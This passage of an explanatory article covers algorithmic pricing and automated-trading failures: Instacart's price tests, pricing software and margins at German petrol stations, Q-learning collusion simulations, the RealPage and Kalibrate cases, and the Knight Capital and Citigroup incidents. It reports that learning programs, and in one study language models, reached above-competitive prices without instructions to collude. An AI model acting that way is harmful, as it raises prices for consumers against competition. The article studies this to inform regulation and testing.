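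Neither figure includes the effect of what the seller learns. In the egg example, the shop ends the experiment and charges everyone $4.79. Shoppers who had been seeing $3.99 then pay 80 cents more, and researchers can no longer find a price difference.

### After the experiments

On 22 December 2025, Instacart announced in *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart* that it was ending all such tests immediately, and that families shopping for the same items at the same store and time would now see the same prices. It maintained that the tests had never used personal data or responded to supply and demand. Repeating the synchronised shopping would check whether Instacart had kept its promise and whether the tests had caused the price differences, which should have disappeared if so. Retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts on customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart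 Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform*.

Reuters reported on 17 December, before the announcement, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, was investigating Instacart. Inside Retail's *FTC reportedly probing Instacart's controversial AI pricing tool* relays a report that the agency had formally demanded information about Eversight. The $60 million settlement that Instacart reached with the FTC the next day concerned delivery fees and subscriptions, not the price tests.

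In January 2026, New York's Attorney General demanded details of the experiments under a state law that had taken effect two months earlier. The law requires companies that use personal data to set individual prices to display a notice near the price that reads "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." According to Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026), Instacart carried the notice on some store pages. Instacart added that some prices varied because of randomised tests, and that it used personal information such as a delivery address to calculate fees. Shoppers still couldn't tell from these disclosures whether their data had affected the price of a particular item.

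Laws on personalised pricing may not cover random price experiments. Maryland and New Jersey banned personalised grocery prices in 2026, and in August the FTC proposed a policy that would require businesses to disclose personalised prices and the data behind them, as Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Personalized Pricing Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains. The proposal defines personalised pricing by its use of personal data, which a truly random test doesn't need. But part of the FTC's reasoning would apply equally to random tests. National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) quotes the agency's view that consumers reasonably expect to see the same price as anyone else at the same place and time. Senator Chuck Schumer had asked for a prominent on-screen label whenever a shopper is part of a random test.

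On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart and Target, to explain how they use personal data in setting prices or pay. The companies must answer within 45 days of receiving the orders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (2026), Instacart said that it doesn't use personal information to set prices and that retailers set the prices on its site. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) reports that most of the questions cover the period since January 2023. Instacart began offering the tests that year, so the answers could show what information its program used to group customers.

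## Petrol stations and pricing programs that learn

A repricing program on Amazon follows a rule set by the seller. Other pricing programs learn their own rule by trying prices, recording the profit and choosing the most profitable prices more often. When two competitors both use programs that learn, they may end up charging supra-competitive prices, which are higher than those that independently competing firms would settle on. This looks irrational from outside because neither program undercuts the other, even though a slightly lower price could win customers.

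Economists have looked for this effect at German petrol stations, which must disclose their prices, so researchers have a detailed price history for every station in the country. Learning programs became widely available there in 2017. One of them, Pricecast Fuel from the Danish company a2i Systems, sets a price based on a station's past sales, its competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather, then uses the resulting sales in its next calculation. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that adopting such software raised margins (the pump price minus taxes and the cost of crude oil), but only at stations that had competitors.

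### Dating an event that nobody recorded

No public record shows which stations bought the software, or when. The researchers inferred both from structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how a station sets its prices. They tracked how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it answered a competitor's change, and how strongly its price responded to crude oil shocks and local weather. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, explain the method in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

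For each of these four behaviours, the researchers tested every week as a possible break from the old pattern and kept the week with the strongest statistical evidence. Because a single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met that condition, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market. The method doesn't assume that date, so the timing is some reassurance that it detects adoption.

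The test can still miscount adopters. Someone who sets prices by hand may start changing them faster to keep up with a nearby competitor's software, and the test could then count two adopters where there is one. In an early draft, Assad and colleagues (2020) reply that in a large share of markets with two stations, only one station showed the breaks. That would be unusual if keeping up with a competitor were enough to trigger the test.

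Stations also chose whether to adopt, and a well-run station might buy the software but raise its margin for other reasons. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes some stations more likely to adopt but affects their margins in no other way. A brand's headquarters can make adoption easier through subsidies or training, as some did when stations began to take electronic payments. Headquarters' decisions were also unrecorded, so the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted. Using this share removes the influence of individual managers. The results would be misleading if a brand backed the software and changed its general pricing policy in the same months.

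### Margins rose where every competitor had adopted

Clark and Ershov put the average effect of adoption at roughly 15% of the margin. The average hides a sharp difference between markets:

| Stations in the market | Published study | July 2020 draft |
|---|---|---|
| One | No rise after adoption | No significant change |
| Two, one adopter | No rise | No change |
| Two, both adopters | Rise of almost 40% (this figure also covers markets where all of three stations adopted) | Rise of 3.4 cents a litre, or nearly 30% |

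The draft's 3.4 cents would add €1.70 to the price of a 50-litre tank. The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. The draft tracked three behaviours instead of four, allowed eight weeks between breaks, and put the average effect at 12%. Another version of the working paper, listed under Assad's name, gives an average of 9%, and 28% where there were two stations and both adopted pricing programs. In every version, there was no effect when only one of the two stations adopted them.

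This pattern suggests that the software probably raises margins by affecting competition between stations. If it did so only by forecasting demand better or following wholesale costs more closely, stations without competitors would gain too. A brand-wide change in pricing policy should also have raised margins at those stations.

In the 2020 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after adoption. This delay suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, because margins should have risen at once if the programs were just bad at competing. Clark and Ershov add that once every station in a market had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. Such quick cuts leave the competitor little time to profit from a lower price.

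The programs may have learned to do this, but a fixed rule to match every cut would look the same in the data. The researchers never saw the programs' code and couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company in the study.

### Why a price cut may not pay

Two neighbouring stations would both earn more if neither undercut the other, yet each has a reason to undercut. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple game with this structure. Two sellers with no costs serve 60 customers, and each customer buys one unit from the cheaper seller if the price is at most 4. When both sellers charge 4, they split the customers and earn 4 × 30 = 120 each. If one cuts its price to 3 while the other stays at 4, the cheaper seller serves all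 60 customers and earns 180.

The cut pays if there is only one round. But suppose that the other seller responds by charging 1 for a round, and that both then return to 4. The seller that cut its price earns 180 and then 30, or 210 over the two rounds, when leaving the price alone would have earned 240. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Staying at 4 is at least as good as cutting when

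120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ,

which is true when δ is 2/3 or more. Patient sellers can therefore keep the price at 4 without ever communicating, because each expects a cut to cost more than it brings in. Economists call this tacit collusion.

High prices alone don't prove collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) use the word only for prices sustained by rewards and punishments, since sellers may also charge too much because they have failed to find a better price. They argue that the difference matters in practice because firms would soon drop a program that was badly failing to maximise profit, but would keep one that had found a profitable arrangement.

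### A table of estimated profits

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs would find such an arrangement by themselves. The programs competed in a simulated market using Q-learning, a simple method of learning from trial and error. They had no instruction to collude, no way to communicate and no prior knowledge of the market.

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. In the basic version of the market there are 15 possible prices, and a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round. The table therefore has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate, called Q, of all the profit the program will make if it charges that price in that situation and the best-looking price in every later round. After each round, the program revises the one cell it has just used:

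Q_new(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × Q_old(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max Q_old(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price charged, π the profit earned in the round and *s′* the situation that follows. The last term is the highest estimate in the row for *s′*. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one round can move the estimate. In an example with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the old estimate is 6.00, the profit is 0.32 and the highest estimate in the row for *s′* is 6.40. The round gives a value of 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40 = 6.40, so the estimate moves from 6.00 to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.40 = 6.06.

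The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row. With a small probability, it instead explores by picking a price at random. Instacart's price tests were a similar kind of exploration. The probability shrinks during training until the program always charges the price with the highest estimate.

To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues use a profit index:

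profit index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a single owner of both firms would. In the basic market, the competitive price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925. Under the market's demand formula, each seller earns about 0.2230 a round at the competitive price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.775, each earns about 0.3220, and the index is 0.0990 / 0.1145, or about 0.865. The index is this high even though the price is only 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, because the last part of the price increase adds little profit.

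Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one. In the basic market, the profit index was about 85%. The index fell with more competitors, but remained substantial with three or four. Prices also stayed high when the sellers had different costs and when demand varied at random.

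### Forcing one price cut

To test whether the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round once both had finished learning. The rival program cut its price in response, and then both prices rose back to their earlier level.

The result is easy to reproduce. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and forced the same cut. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.303 from a starting level of 1.775, and 98% of the pairs returned to their earlier prices. The program that undercut gained an average of 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs. The threat in the 60-customer game would produce the same pattern.

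### Other routes to the same prices

Several economists accept that the prices are high but doubt that a learned threat keeps them there. Abada and Lambin blame too little exploration. A program that has seldom tried a low price in some situation has a poor estimate of what it would earn there, and may pass over a price cut that would raise its profit. Because the program explores less and less during training, it never corrects the error. If Abada and Lambin are right, prices should fall once a program also learns what the prices it didn't charge would have earned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes made that change to programs that value only the current round, and that prices dropped to the competitive level.

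Hansen, Misra and Pai obtained high prices from programs that cannot punish a rival, because each program tracks only what it has earned at each price and not what the rival charged. In the 60-customer game, suppose two of these programs happen to try 4 in the same rounds and 3 in the same rounds. Each records a profit of 120 at 4 and 90 at 3, so 4 looks better. Neither records the 180 it would earn by charging 3 while the other charges 4. If this explanation is right, putting each program's experiments on its own random schedule should bring prices down.

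Epivent and Lambin suspect that the apparent punishment is a by-product of learning. When they forced one program to raise its price instead of cutting it, the rival program still responded with a price war. A firm gains when its competitor charges more, so it has no obvious reason to retaliate. Epivent and Lambin accept that punishing every price change, up or down, could in theory sustain high prices, but they know of no human cartel that has worked that way.

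High prices can persist even when one seller ignores its rival completely. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a market in which one seller uses a program with no "swap regret". By the end, such a program couldn't have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another, given what its rival charged. A seller that always charged 4 against a rival at 4 in the 60-customer game would have swap regret, because charging 3 would have earned it 180 a round instead of 120. When two programs without swap regret face each other, they end up at competitive prices.

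The result changes when the other seller draws its price at random from a fixed list each round, whatever its rival does. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the most profitable list, which gives surprisingly large probabilities to very high prices and smaller ones to a wide range of lower prices. Because its rival's price is usually high, the learning program does best by charging a lot too. The random seller then profits in the rounds when its price happens to be lower. The two sellers earn nearly the same, and neither can do better by switching to a different program.

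Computer scientist Jason Hartline told Quanta Magazine that this isn't collusion, because collusion takes two and a single seller must always have some way to stay out of it. He thinks regulators should allow only pricing programs without swap regret, which he and his colleagues can check for without seeing the code. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) supports the idea by proving that two sellers charging supra-competitive prices cannot both be free of calibrated regret, a closely related measure, so an audit would catch at least one. But Aaron Roth, who worked on the no-threats result, points out that "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", and that the law has not usually forbidden this.

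These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes something:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned threat | No sequence of price cuts pays, once the rival has responded | Calculate the best possible reply to the rival program |
| Too little exploration | Prices fall when programs learn what untried prices would have earned | Supply those missing profits during training |
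| Experiments that move together | Prices fall when the programs experiment independently | Give each program its own random schedule |
| By-product of learning | A forced rise brings the same price war as a forced cut | Force one program to raise its price |
| High prices without a threat | One seller's prices don't react to the other's | Change one seller's price, watch the other's, and check both for regret |

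More than one explanation can be true of the same pair of programs. For example, a program that explored too little would also have untested and fairly arbitrary responses to unfamiliar prices, and those responses could look like punishment.

### Testing the threat itself

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran several of these tests on their 1,024 pairs, with learning switched off so that the programs couldn't adapt during a test. The rival program reacted the same way to a forced price rise as to a forced cut. In 960 of the pairs, its price dropped from about 1.78 to about 1.51 and then recovered, as Epivent and Lambin had found.

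The recovery was weak evidence of a strategy. Once learning stops, each situation leads to exactly one next situation, so a researcher can follow all 225 of them to see where they end. In 914 pairs, every starting point led to the same price or the same repeating sequence of prices, so those pairs would have returned to their old prices after any disturbance. Prices can also return without training. Pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, against 99% for the trained pairs. Training also made the return faster and the price higher.

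The researchers then paired the trained programs with a rival they had written themselves. It charged the high price until someone undercut it, and then charged the competitive price forever. A program that had learned how threats work should have kept charging the high price. Instead, 77% of the programs undercut this rival within four rounds and lost the high profits for good. The researchers also wrote working punishment rules by hand in the same table format, which showed that the table was large enough to hold a better rule.

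They also calculated the most profitable series of prices against each trained partner, which would have raised a program's profit by an average of 17.5%. The programs' reactions make a single price cut unprofitable, but a seller that planned several moves ahead could have exploited them. Prices stayed high because neither program ever tried the more profitable moves.

This is strong evidence against a full-blown threat in these programs. The reactions still matter, since a firm that tried one price cut and lost money might well stop experimenting. The programs had also trained for a fixed number of rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the available gain fell to 10.4%. Their results cover only one learning method in one simulated market.

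In the test with the clearest practical meaning, the researchers paired programs from different training runs. The average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134 on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, so what the programs had learned was useful mainly with the partners they had trained with. Calvano and colleagues had tried something similar with learning left on. Their profit index dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

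### From the simulation to the forecourt

The simulations are a poor explanation for the German margins, because Q-learning of this kind needs hundreds of thousands of rounds. A station that changed its price ten times a day would take about 55 years to complete 200,000 rounds, yet German margins began to rise after about one year. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Normann and colleagues cite research in which 27% of companies selling repricing software described their programs as self-learning, but that term also covers many other methods. Pricecast Fuel, for example, uses neural networks and trains on historical data before it sets any prices.

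A vendor could do the slow part of the training beforehand in a simulated market. The change-of-partner results suggest that this would help only if the program later competed against one like its training partner, as would happen if stations on both sides of a road bought the same product. This is one reason Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out which software each station uses. They also suggest that regulators test programs in simulated markets before firms use them and flag any that punish price cuts. A regulator who forced only price cuts could mistake a by-product of learning for a threat, so the tests should also include price rises and unfamiliar rivals.

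Large language models shorten the learning period because they already have general knowledge of business from their training text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets, and the models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes to the wording of the instructions, which a manager might think harmless, altered how high the prices went. Changing the wording while keeping the market fixed is a counterfactual test, so the result is good evidence that the wording was one of the causes. It also means that findings for one model and one set of instructions may not apply to others, particularly as newer models have since replaced those in the study.

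People still decide whether to use a pricing program, and they may override its prices. Normann and colleagues had 300 participants play the 60-customer game in three groups of 100. The first group set prices by hand. The second could let a Q-learning program set every price for a whole game. The third could take the program's price as a recommendation and override it in any round. Each participant played five games, and after each round the game had a 95% chance of continuing.

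The researchers had trained the program against other programs beforehand. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise charges 1. Two copies of it stay at 4. Undercutting it earns less than cooperating. A player who charges 3 whenever the program charges 4, and 1 whenever it charges 1, earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, compared with 120 for cooperating.

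Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the program, depending on the game and the group, and more did so when they could override it. In the first game, prices were highest in the group that could delegate completely. The program colludes reliably with its own copy, but participants kept undercutting it or overriding its advice, and fewer adopted it in later games. By the last game, both groups with access to the program had lower prices than the group without it.

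A small experiment with business students found the opposite. In Miklós-Thal's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024), three sellers competed in each market over two weeks, and in some markets they could use simple rules such as matching a competitor's price. The sellers combined those rules with minimum prices to stop price wars, and their prices and profits moved closer to collusive levels. The students chose the rules themselves, whereas Normann's participants could only accept or reject a strategy that a program had learned. Miklós-Thal also showed theoretically that better demand forecasts can make collusion harder, because each seller is more tempted to undercut when it predicts high demand. Both findings leave open the possibility that fast price-matching raised German margins more than anything the software learned.

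Newer field evidence comes from online shops. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) examines whether the effect of pricing programs depends on how hard it is for shoppers to search. Shoppers look at fewer products before buying in categories such as office products, sports and tools than in clothing or pet supplies. The study finds a negative interaction between search costs and the use of pricing programs, which fits its model's prediction that programs can benefit shoppers where searching is costly. But the researchers couldn't see which sellers used a program, so they inferred it from how closely a seller's prices moved with its competitors'. Sellers who set prices by hand would also score highly on that measure if their costs rose and fell together.

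### Shared software and rents

On 22 June 2026, drivers in California sued the company behind Kalibrate, a petrol-pricing program, and several retailers that use it. They claim that stations give the program confidential data on costs and sales, and that the program helps the stations avoid competing (Rico, 2026, *Gas station owners have found a use for AI, lawsuit says*). The complaint describes a "restoration" tool that raises prices at nearly all the stations in an area at about the same time. This would resemble the price resets on Amazon if sellers there coordinated them. According to the Daily Journal, the defendants run more than 1,700 stations, about 10% of the state's total. No court has ruled on these allegations.

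The mechanism alleged in the case differs from the one in the simulations, where Calvano's programs saw only public prices and had no connection to each other. If competitors give private data to one company and follow its advice, that company can coordinate them directly, without any program having to learn. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to the managers of large apartment buildings. Critics say competing landlords gave it private information about their tenants' leases, and that it used this information to advise all of them. The advice looked odd partly because landlords normally dislike vacancies, yet a landlord might collect more rent in total by leaving more apartments empty.

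A hypothetical landlord lets 97 of 100 flats at $2,000 a month, for a total of $194,000. If the landlord raises the rent to $2,100 and nearby buildings don't raise theirs, some tenants move to those buildings, only 90 flats stay let, and the total drops to $189,000. If the nearby buildings raise their rents too, tenants have fewer places to go, so 94 flats stay let and the total rises to $197,400, even though three more flats are empty than before. The increase is profitable only if competitors also raise their rents, so a program that advised all of the landlords could make it worthwhile for each.

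A landlord might keep a flat empty without coordinating with others, either because it has few competitors or because it expects a busier season. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore looked at rents and vacancies across many buildings. According to Spann and colleagues, they estimated that at least 25% of the buildings in their data, with 34% of the flats, were using pricing software by 2019. Rents in those buildings responded more to booms and busts than rents in other buildings in the same market, a pattern that good forecasting alone would produce.

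To separate forecasting from coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim compared two models of how landlords set rents. In the first, each landlord maximises its own profit and loses out when a tenant moves to another landlord's building. In the second, landlords with the same software maximise their combined profit, so raising the rent costs them less because some of the tenants who leave move to another of their buildings. The second model fitted the data better. The finding depends on how well the researchers estimated where tenants would go when rents rose, and it doesn't show whether private data was the cause. To examine that, an investigator could use RealPage's own records to run the program on the same buildings with and without competitors' private data, and compare the rents it recommends.

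Even then, cutting off the data might not lower prices. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studied petrol retailers after an antitrust settlement in which one firm lost access to its rivals' detailed, frequently updated prices while the others kept theirs. Competition weakened and margins rose. The firm without the data could no longer react quickly to its rivals, so in effect it was committed to its own prices. Replaying RealPage's program would show how the data changed its advice on a given day, but not how landlords would behave after months without the data.

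The Justice Department sued RealPage over its effect on rents and had settled by June 2026, according to Rico, but several state attorneys general were still suing RealPage and numerous property managers. The department's case therefore ended without a trial verdict on whether the software had raised rents. California changed its antitrust law in 2025. Businesses there may now be fixing prices if shared software leads them to charge a common rate, even if they never communicate directly, according to an article reposted by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

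## Knight Capital's erroneous orders, 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because one of its eight order-routing servers was running old software. In about 45 minutes, while trying to complete 212 small customer orders, Knight traded 397 million shares. This looked senseless from outside because Knight was trading huge quantities at prices its own orders were making worse.

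The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, traced Knight's loss through the firm's software, servers and internal emails, whereas the researchers who studied German petrol stations never saw the pricing programs. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out its findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

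### A counter, a flag and a missed server

An order router is a program that decides where to send an order and how to divide it. Knight's router, SMARS, received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges. A parent order to buy 500 shares might become five child orders for 100 shares each. The router has to count the shares bought so far so that it stops sending child orders once the parent order is filled.

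SMARS had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares executed and stopped sending child orders when the count reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's sequence so that another application could use it. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, so it did not discover that the function would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

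In 2012, Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that came with each order. A "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code but still started Power Peg on servers with the old code, so reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code.

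Staff installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed the eighth server. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg. In the 500-share example, Power Peg would keep sending child orders while its count was below 500. Without a working counter, the count would stay below 500 however many shares the server bought. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to SMARS.

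Knight traded an average of almost 1.9 million shares for each of the 212 parent orders. According to the SEC's order, there were over 4 million executions, or completed trades, which is roughly 1,500 a second. (The settlement announcement, SEC (2013), puts the number of orders at more than 4 million, but the SEC's order gives the number SMARS sent only as "millions".) Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

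Knight's own trading had moved many of the prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume. Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, reported that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. A firm whose own buying pushes up a price usually loses money when it sells, because the price tends to fall back once the buying stops.

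Knight first put its loss at about $440 million, in a statement quoted in Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos*. It later raised the figure to $461.1 million. The New York Stock Exchange reversed trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least 30% outside their normal range, according to The Register's *How one bad algorithm cost traders $440m* (2012).

### Looking for the fault while it ran

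Knight's systems produced a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, while SMARS was processing orders for pre-market trading, an internal system sent staff emails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the open. The incomplete installation caused both these emails and the later loss, although the 212 orders that led to the loss were separate from the pre-market orders.

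Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody used them after the market opened, although searching them for "SMARS" would have turned up the name of the faulty function. Someone who read one might have found it reassuring, since Power Peg was supposed to be disabled.

The engineering blog post *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) argues that people can find missed warnings in any outage once they know what to look for. It asks whether the 97 emails would seem as damning if there had been one or 10,000. To judge how easy the emails were to miss, an investigator would also need to know how many other automated messages the same people received that morning, but the SEC's order does not include that number.

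At the open, senior staff could see that something was wrong because large positions were building up in an internal account. The account held, among other things, trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Because it mixed positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen showed positions without the limits that applied to them, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

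Knight's technology team searched for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since the new function and the trouble had started on the same morning. Going back to the last working version is an ordinary response when something breaks after an update, according to Kitchen Soap. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, also blamed the new software in a television interview that week (Cendrowski, 2012, *Why Knight won't be the only one*).

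Removing the new code from the seven servers made matters worse, because the old software left on them still contained Power Peg. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", and they now started Power Peg on those servers too. The old software had presumably been harmless the week before because no orders were using the flag.

Reversing a recent change can add a second fault if the change didn't cause the first one. Comparing the servers would have given the team evidence against its guess that the new code was at fault, since the seven servers with the new code were working and the one without it was not. Removing the code from one server first would have limited the damage from a wrong guess. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the erroneous orders even before anyone knew the cause, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect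 it.

### Causes and missing limits

Several things had to go wrong for Knight to lose this much money, and correcting any one of them would have prevented or greatly reduced the loss.

| When | What went wrong | If Knight had corrected it | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight left Power Peg on its servers | The flag would have had no old function to start | Root cause |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter without retesting Power Peg | Power Peg would have stopped when each order was complete | Contributing cause |
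| 2012 | The new code reused Power Peg's flag | The new orders would not have started Power Peg | Contributing cause |
| July 2012 | A technician missed one server, and nobody checked | The eighth server would have worked like the others | Contributing cause |
| 1 August 2012 | No automatic control stopped the excess orders | The fault would have occurred, but cost far less | Missing limit |

If the root cause is the earliest fault or choice whose correction would have prevented the behaviour, it is the decision to leave Power Peg in place. But that decision did no harm for nine years, and deleting one old function would have protected Knight only against this particular accident. A limit on outgoing orders would also have caught faults nobody had thought of.

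Knight had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but its controls on the orders SMARS sent out were inadequate. It didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212.

The account holding the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block orders. After 45 minutes, the unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, an average increase of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the trading within about a second.

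American regulations already required limits of this kind. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give others that access. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. It must also keep a written description of these controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

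Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. It mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without examining what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system used test data left over from a weekend exercise to quote prices in the live market, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. After the 2012 loss, Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

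Kitchen Soap objects that words such as "reasonably designed" let a regulator judge controls by the outcome. Knight had the same controls on 31 July, when nothing went wrong, and presumably thought they were adequate. The objection is fair for the vaguer findings, but Knight broke the rule by having no automatic block tied to its capital, whether or not an accident followed.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

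On 2 May 2022, the American bank Citigroup sent a huge mistaken order from London to European stock markets after a person typed a number into the wrong box. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly identical accounts of the day.

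A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, and the basket was worth $444 billion according to the notices.

The trader did check the size of the order, using a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. But a data feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

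The software then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were for hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were for soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One of the soft blocks applied to any basket worth over $100 million, but because of the missing data, its warning showed only that the total value could not be found. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

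The bank's controls stopped most of the basket in stages:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the algorithmic trading system, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
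| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then and lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares excluding Britain had fallen just over 4% below its previous close. The selling algorithm worked as designed. It was spreading the orders over the day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had accepted.

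A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. There was also no hard block on orders very large compared with a stock's usual daily trading, although one existed for orders that bypassed the bank's trading algorithms.

Other controls existed but were too loose. The hard block allowed stock orders of up to $2 billion each, a limit Citigroup later cut to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and didn't review it again until after the incident.

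As at Knight, staff received warnings but didn't connect them to the problem. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When the market fell, staff on the covering desk called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. The trader found the mistake at 9:07 a.m. while checking a risk system, which showed a negative exposure of $800 million, growing rapidly, instead of a positive exposure of $1.075 billion. The trader canceled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts.

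The Prudential Regulation Authority calls the typing error the immediate cause and treats the missing and badly set controls as separate failings. It also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and never tested how an order passed through all of them. The authority fined Citigroup £33.9 million, and the FCA fined the firm another £27.8 million.

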